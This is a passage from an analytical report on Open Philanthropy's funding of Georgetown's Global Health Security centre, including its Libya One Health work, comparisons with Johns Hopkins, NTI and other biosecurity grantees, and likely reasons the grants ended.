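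The Libya project that Open Philanthropy supported in 2018 is just as hard to trace. GHSS lists a Libya assessment from 2016, but that was for the US State Department and came before the grant. It lists nothing from 2017 to 2022 with Libya in the title. Libya had a JEE in 2018, and GHSS's data may have been useful for it, but this is only a guess.

GHSS researchers later published a study of Libya, *Using One Health assessments to leverage endemic disease frameworks* (Miller, Elmselati and colleagues, 2023), which examined how the country detects and responds to diseases that spread from animals to people. They adapted a method that the team had already used in countries including Iraq and Jordan. Libyan officials chose five priority diseases, and the researchers took them through invented outbreaks by video call to map how samples, patients and information would move. They found that communication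 was good within the human and animal health services but limited between the two at local level, and that advanced testing was concentrated in Tripoli. They recommended building on the existing surveillance of brucellosis, a common livestock disease, to detect newer threats such as Rift Valley fever.

This is close to what Open Philanthropy had asked for, a way to collect data in a country where conflict makes that difficult. But the team did the work during the COVID-19 pandemic, at least two years after the small grant, using a method that predated it. A 2024 paper on the border between Libya and Tunisia, with several of the same authors, is even further removed from the grant. None of this later work can be tied to Open Philanthropy's money.

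The 2023 study by Miller and colleagues seems to have been useful in Libya. In February 2025, WHO's Libya office led a workshop in Tripoli where 70 people from Libyan ministries, disease control agencies and universities planned how the human, animal and environmental health services could work together. The workshop produced a plan with 26 activities. *Strengthening Libya's pandemic preparedness using the National Bridging Workshop One Health Roadmap* (Saidouni, Ghazy and colleagues, 2026) cites the Miller study to explain why rabies and leishmaniasis were two of the workshop's four scenarios. The paper has no Georgetown authors and declares no outside funding.

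## The centre's place among Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants

Open Philanthropy first became interested in biosecurity because of the possibility of an outbreak bad enough to damage civilisation worldwide. Tracking health aid and collecting data on Libya's preparedness are not closely related to that concern. GHSS was one of several policy organisations the programme funded in its early years, and it received much less than the largest of them.

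### What the programme set out to do

Open Philanthropy's staff first examined biosecurity in a brief investigation, *Biosecurity*, which drew mainly on conversations with four people in the field. Staff saw global health as a set of continuing problems that countries manage locally or regionally, and biosecurity as a set of unlikely events that could affect the whole world. The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, though less than 10 percent of it went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. Private money was scarce. The Sloan Foundation spent $44 million between 2000 and 2010 and then left the field. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, the only foundation staff knew of with a dedicated programme, spent about $1.5 million in 2011. Staff suspected that a new funder would achieve the most through advocacy, because governments were already spending so much.

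Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, ranked biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks he would choose to work on. He thought natural pandemics, especially flu, were probably the greatest threat at the time, and that new biotechnology could become a greater one. In early 2015, Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority among these risks and began looking for a specialist to run the work. Its staff expected some projects to help against both natural pandemics and future engineered ones. Such projects can show results sooner, which makes them easier to sustain, but staff warned that they could distract from the long-run aim.

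Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme focused on events that might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 flu killed. Claire Zabel, who worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, described this focus in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* (2017), a talk to effective altruists (EAs), members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. She said that Ebola and Zika were tragic for the people afflicted but had no realistic chance of bringing down civilisation. She saw "really amazing work" to do on smaller risks, but Open Philanthropy hadn't focused on it and she didn't expect that to change.

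Her best guess was that deliberate attacks posed the greatest risk of catastrophe, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. She argued that no natural disease had recently come close to ending civilisation, while gene editing and cheap DNA synthesis were giving attackers new options. She conceded that global travel had made natural pandemics more dangerous, and that large deliberate attacks had little precedent either. She considered all of these views preliminary.

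The case for funding a centre like GHSS depends heavily on whether preparing for ordinary outbreaks also helps in a catastrophe. Zabel called this an open question. She thought persuading governments to take biosecurity seriously might help equally with both, while drugs and vaccines against engineered pathogens would mostly help with the worst cases. A year later, in *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, she reported that some neglected areas seemed to matter almost only in a catastrophe. She also reported an objection from within the field that speculative worries might divert money from people suffering now, and called it "very reasonable".

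GHSS's work fits these priorities unevenly. Planning for biological attacks addresses the kind of event Open Philanthropy feared most, although many attacks, such as one with anthrax, would fall far below its threshold. Better laboratories and better-spent aid mainly help with ordinary outbreaks, but they would also help in a catastrophe if they let a country stop an epidemic before it spread abroad.

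### The comparison with Johns Hopkins

In January 2017, two months before the first GHSS grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million over three years to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a US think tank founded in 1998. That was about 4.6 times what GHSS received over the same length of time. The table compares the reasoning in Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) with its reasoning for GHSS.

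| | Johns Hopkins | GHSS |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the field | Little recent work on global catastrophic risks, and little independent policy research | Few similar centres, most with little or no work on biosecurity |
| Catastrophic risk | About a third of the centre's funding and staff time | Not mentioned |
| Dependence on government money | The grant would free leaders' time and allow franker advice | The grant would free slightly over half of core staff time |
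| Use of the money | Mostly unrestricted | Mostly three named activities |
| Judgement of the recipient | The "preeminent" US think tank in the field | Leaders with international reputations |
| Stated doubts | Several, including a lower priority on catastrophic risk than the funder's own | None |
| Outside opinions | Other experts in the field | None mentioned |

Open Philanthropy made almost the same argument about government money for both centres. It thought that federal contracts kept good researchers from their best work, and it offered funding to free up their time. Roughly half of the Johns Hopkins grant replaced other income. The grant was $5.3 million a year, but staff expected the centre's annual budget to rise by only $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to about $8 million. About $1.5 million a year would let researchers give up less useful projects, and $1.3 million would partly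 replace support from the centre's former host in Pittsburgh.

The clearest difference from the Johns Hopkins grant is in work on catastrophic risk. That work takes up a third of the $8 million annual budget at Johns Hopkins, or about $2.7 million a year, which is more than twice GHSS's entire annual grant. Open Philanthropy also defended the other two-thirds of the work at Johns Hopkins, arguing that many of the same systems, such as disease surveillance and ways to distribute medicines, are needed in both small and large outbreaks. It didn't make that argument for GHSS's laboratory project, though it would have applied equally well.

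The table probably overstates the difference in scrutiny. Open Philanthropy wrote at length about the Johns Hopkins grant because that was its largest biosecurity grant to date, and the shorter account of GHSS may leave out doubts that staff discussed privately.

Open Philanthropy then renewed its funding for the Johns Hopkins center and, six months later, gave GHSS an exit grant. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was the grant investigator for the renewal and also handled the exit grant. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) lists the renewal as $20,192,755 over three years. Good Ventures' *CHS* (2019) gives an earlier figure of $19.5 million, which Open Philanthropy updated in July 2022. Johns Hopkins's next three-year grant, in 2023, was for $10 million, about half as much.

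### Other recipients

GHSS was a mid-sized grantee. The grants below range from funding for one researcher's salary and projects to funding for a large non-profit's biosecurity programme.

| Recipient | Work | Early grant | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, later the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Advocacy on US biodefence policy | $300,000 (2015) | $1.3 million (2016), $2,588,162 (2018), $2.97 million (2020) |
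| Megan Palmer, Stanford University | Governance of biotechnology | $643,415 (2016) | $1,625,000 (2019) |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | International biosecurity | $6 million (2017) | $1.9 million (2018), $8 million (2020) |
| SecureBio | Technical research and early detection of pathogens | $1,420,937 (date not stated) | $4 million (2024), $3.43 million (date not stated) |

The panel was among the programme's first major grantees. Open Philanthropy funded its initial activities and renewed support in 2016. It also funded two years of Palmer's research at Stanford, with a third year conditional on progress (Open Philanthropy, 2016). One of her projects studied iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer organisms. In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded her to extend the project and learn how safety practices and competitive incentives affect participants.

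NTI, GHSS's partner in the Munich exercise, is a closer comparison because it too worked on general health security as well as catastrophes. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2017) describes three years of support for NTI's biosecurity programme. Further grants helped NTI create the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by preparedness.

SecureBio is a later kind of grantee. Open Philanthropy funded its research on reducing the risks of advanced biotechnology and gave $3.43 million to its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in genetic material. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* (2024) also lists general support.

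Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is easily confused with GHSS, but it is a separate grantee and its funding is not part of GHSS's total. Open Philanthropy funded CSET mainly because Open Philanthropy was interested in artificial intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* (2019), CSET began with $55 million over five years, nearly eight times the four GHSS grants combined. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $3.33 million to CSET, from the biosecurity programme, for a three-year study of "dual-use" research in biology.

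### Why support for GHSS ended

Open Philanthropy has published no reason for the exit, so every explanation is an inference from its other decisions.

Open Philanthropy may have ended its support for GHSS because it wanted to concentrate on catastrophic risk. It named catastrophic biological risks among the purposes when it renewed its support for Johns Hopkins in 2019 and NTI in 2020, but never in its accounts of the three large GHSS grants. But the programme already had this focus when it chose to fund GHSS in 2017, and it kept supporting Johns Hopkins, which had planned to spend most of its time on general health security. Open Philanthropy was also still interested in deliberate attacks. In March 2020, the month of the exit grant, it recommended a grant to a Washington think tank for work on preventing biological weapons, according to Longterm Wiki's *Council on Strategic Risks*.

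A change of staff may have mattered too. Jaime Yassif led the programme when GHSS received its first grant. According to *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a biography provided to the US Congress, she managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants, which helped support new biosecurity programmes at several leading think tanks, among other work. She then joined NTI to carry out projects under its $1.9 million grant. In April 2019, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the programme had "largely been in transition" while it waited for a new officer to start that month. The officer was presumably Snyder-Beattie. According to Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, he came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group.

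The first large decision about renewing GHSS therefore fell to Snyder-Beattie, who had probably not chosen it as a grantee. But he did not drop all the earlier grantees. He was the investigator for renewals at Johns Hopkins and NTI, and for the $2.97 million grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2020). The change of officer helps more to explain why GHSS was reassessed than why it lost its funding.

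Open Philanthropy may also have expected other funders to step in, though there is little direct evidence of this. GHSS did win large awards later. In early 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, Open Philanthropy said it would be surprised if other funders soon paid for most of the promising work. In May 2020, with COVID-19 drawing money and attention to the field, it still gave NTI another $500,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2020).

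Open Philanthropy may also have been disappointed with the results. GHSS had promised an audit and a laboratory review that do not seem to have been published, but Open Philanthropy's staff may have seen work that never became public.

The most plausible explanation is that a new programme officer reviewed the portfolio and judged that GHSS did less to reduce catastrophic risk than the grantees he renewed. The case for this is moderate at best. It fits the timing and the stated purposes of the grants, but it assumes that he compared the grantees, and Open Philanthropy has never described such a comparison.

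Open Philanthropy made the exit grant as COVID-19 was spreading around the world, in an outbreak that WHO called a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant doesn't mention the outbreak, probably because staff had begun work on the grant before its scale was clear. The timing looks bad for a funder of pandemic preparedness, but the money was useful because it gave GHSS at least two years of flexible support during the pandemic.

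### The programme in 2026

By mid-2026, Open Philanthropy had made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million. GHSS's four grants account for under 3 percent of that money. Snyder-Beattie now leads a team of 11 and has directed over $200 million in grants, at least five times Yassif's total.

The programme now describes its aim as guarding against catastrophic biological risks, "especially ones from advanced technology". It regards COVID-19 as far from the worst case and expects that advances in biotechnology and AI could make future threats more severe than any natural disease. Much of the work it supports is technical:

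- affordable respirators and other breathing protection for essential workers
- metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal an unknown pathogen
- far-UVC light, a form of ultraviolet that can disinfect shared spaces

It also funds work on governance, including international norms against biological weapons, oversight of dual-use research, and screening by companies that make DNA to order, so that they don't supply dangerous sequences. A newer topic is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

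Open Philanthropy still makes substantial grants to policy organisations. It recommended $4.6 million over two years for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and $6.53 million over three years for the Council on Strategic Risks, the latter partly for fellowships and policy work. A university centre on pandemics can also qualify, since Open Philanthropy's list of recent grants includes $450,000 for Brown University's Pandemic Center.

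GHSS's work on responding to biological attacks would therefore still be a reasonable candidate for funding, especially if it addressed engineered pathogens or the Biological Weapons Convention. Its tracking of health aid would be much harder to fund, because the programme's current description doesn't mention donor spending or countries' routine public health capacity. GHSS would have to show that better data on either could help to prevent a catastrophe.
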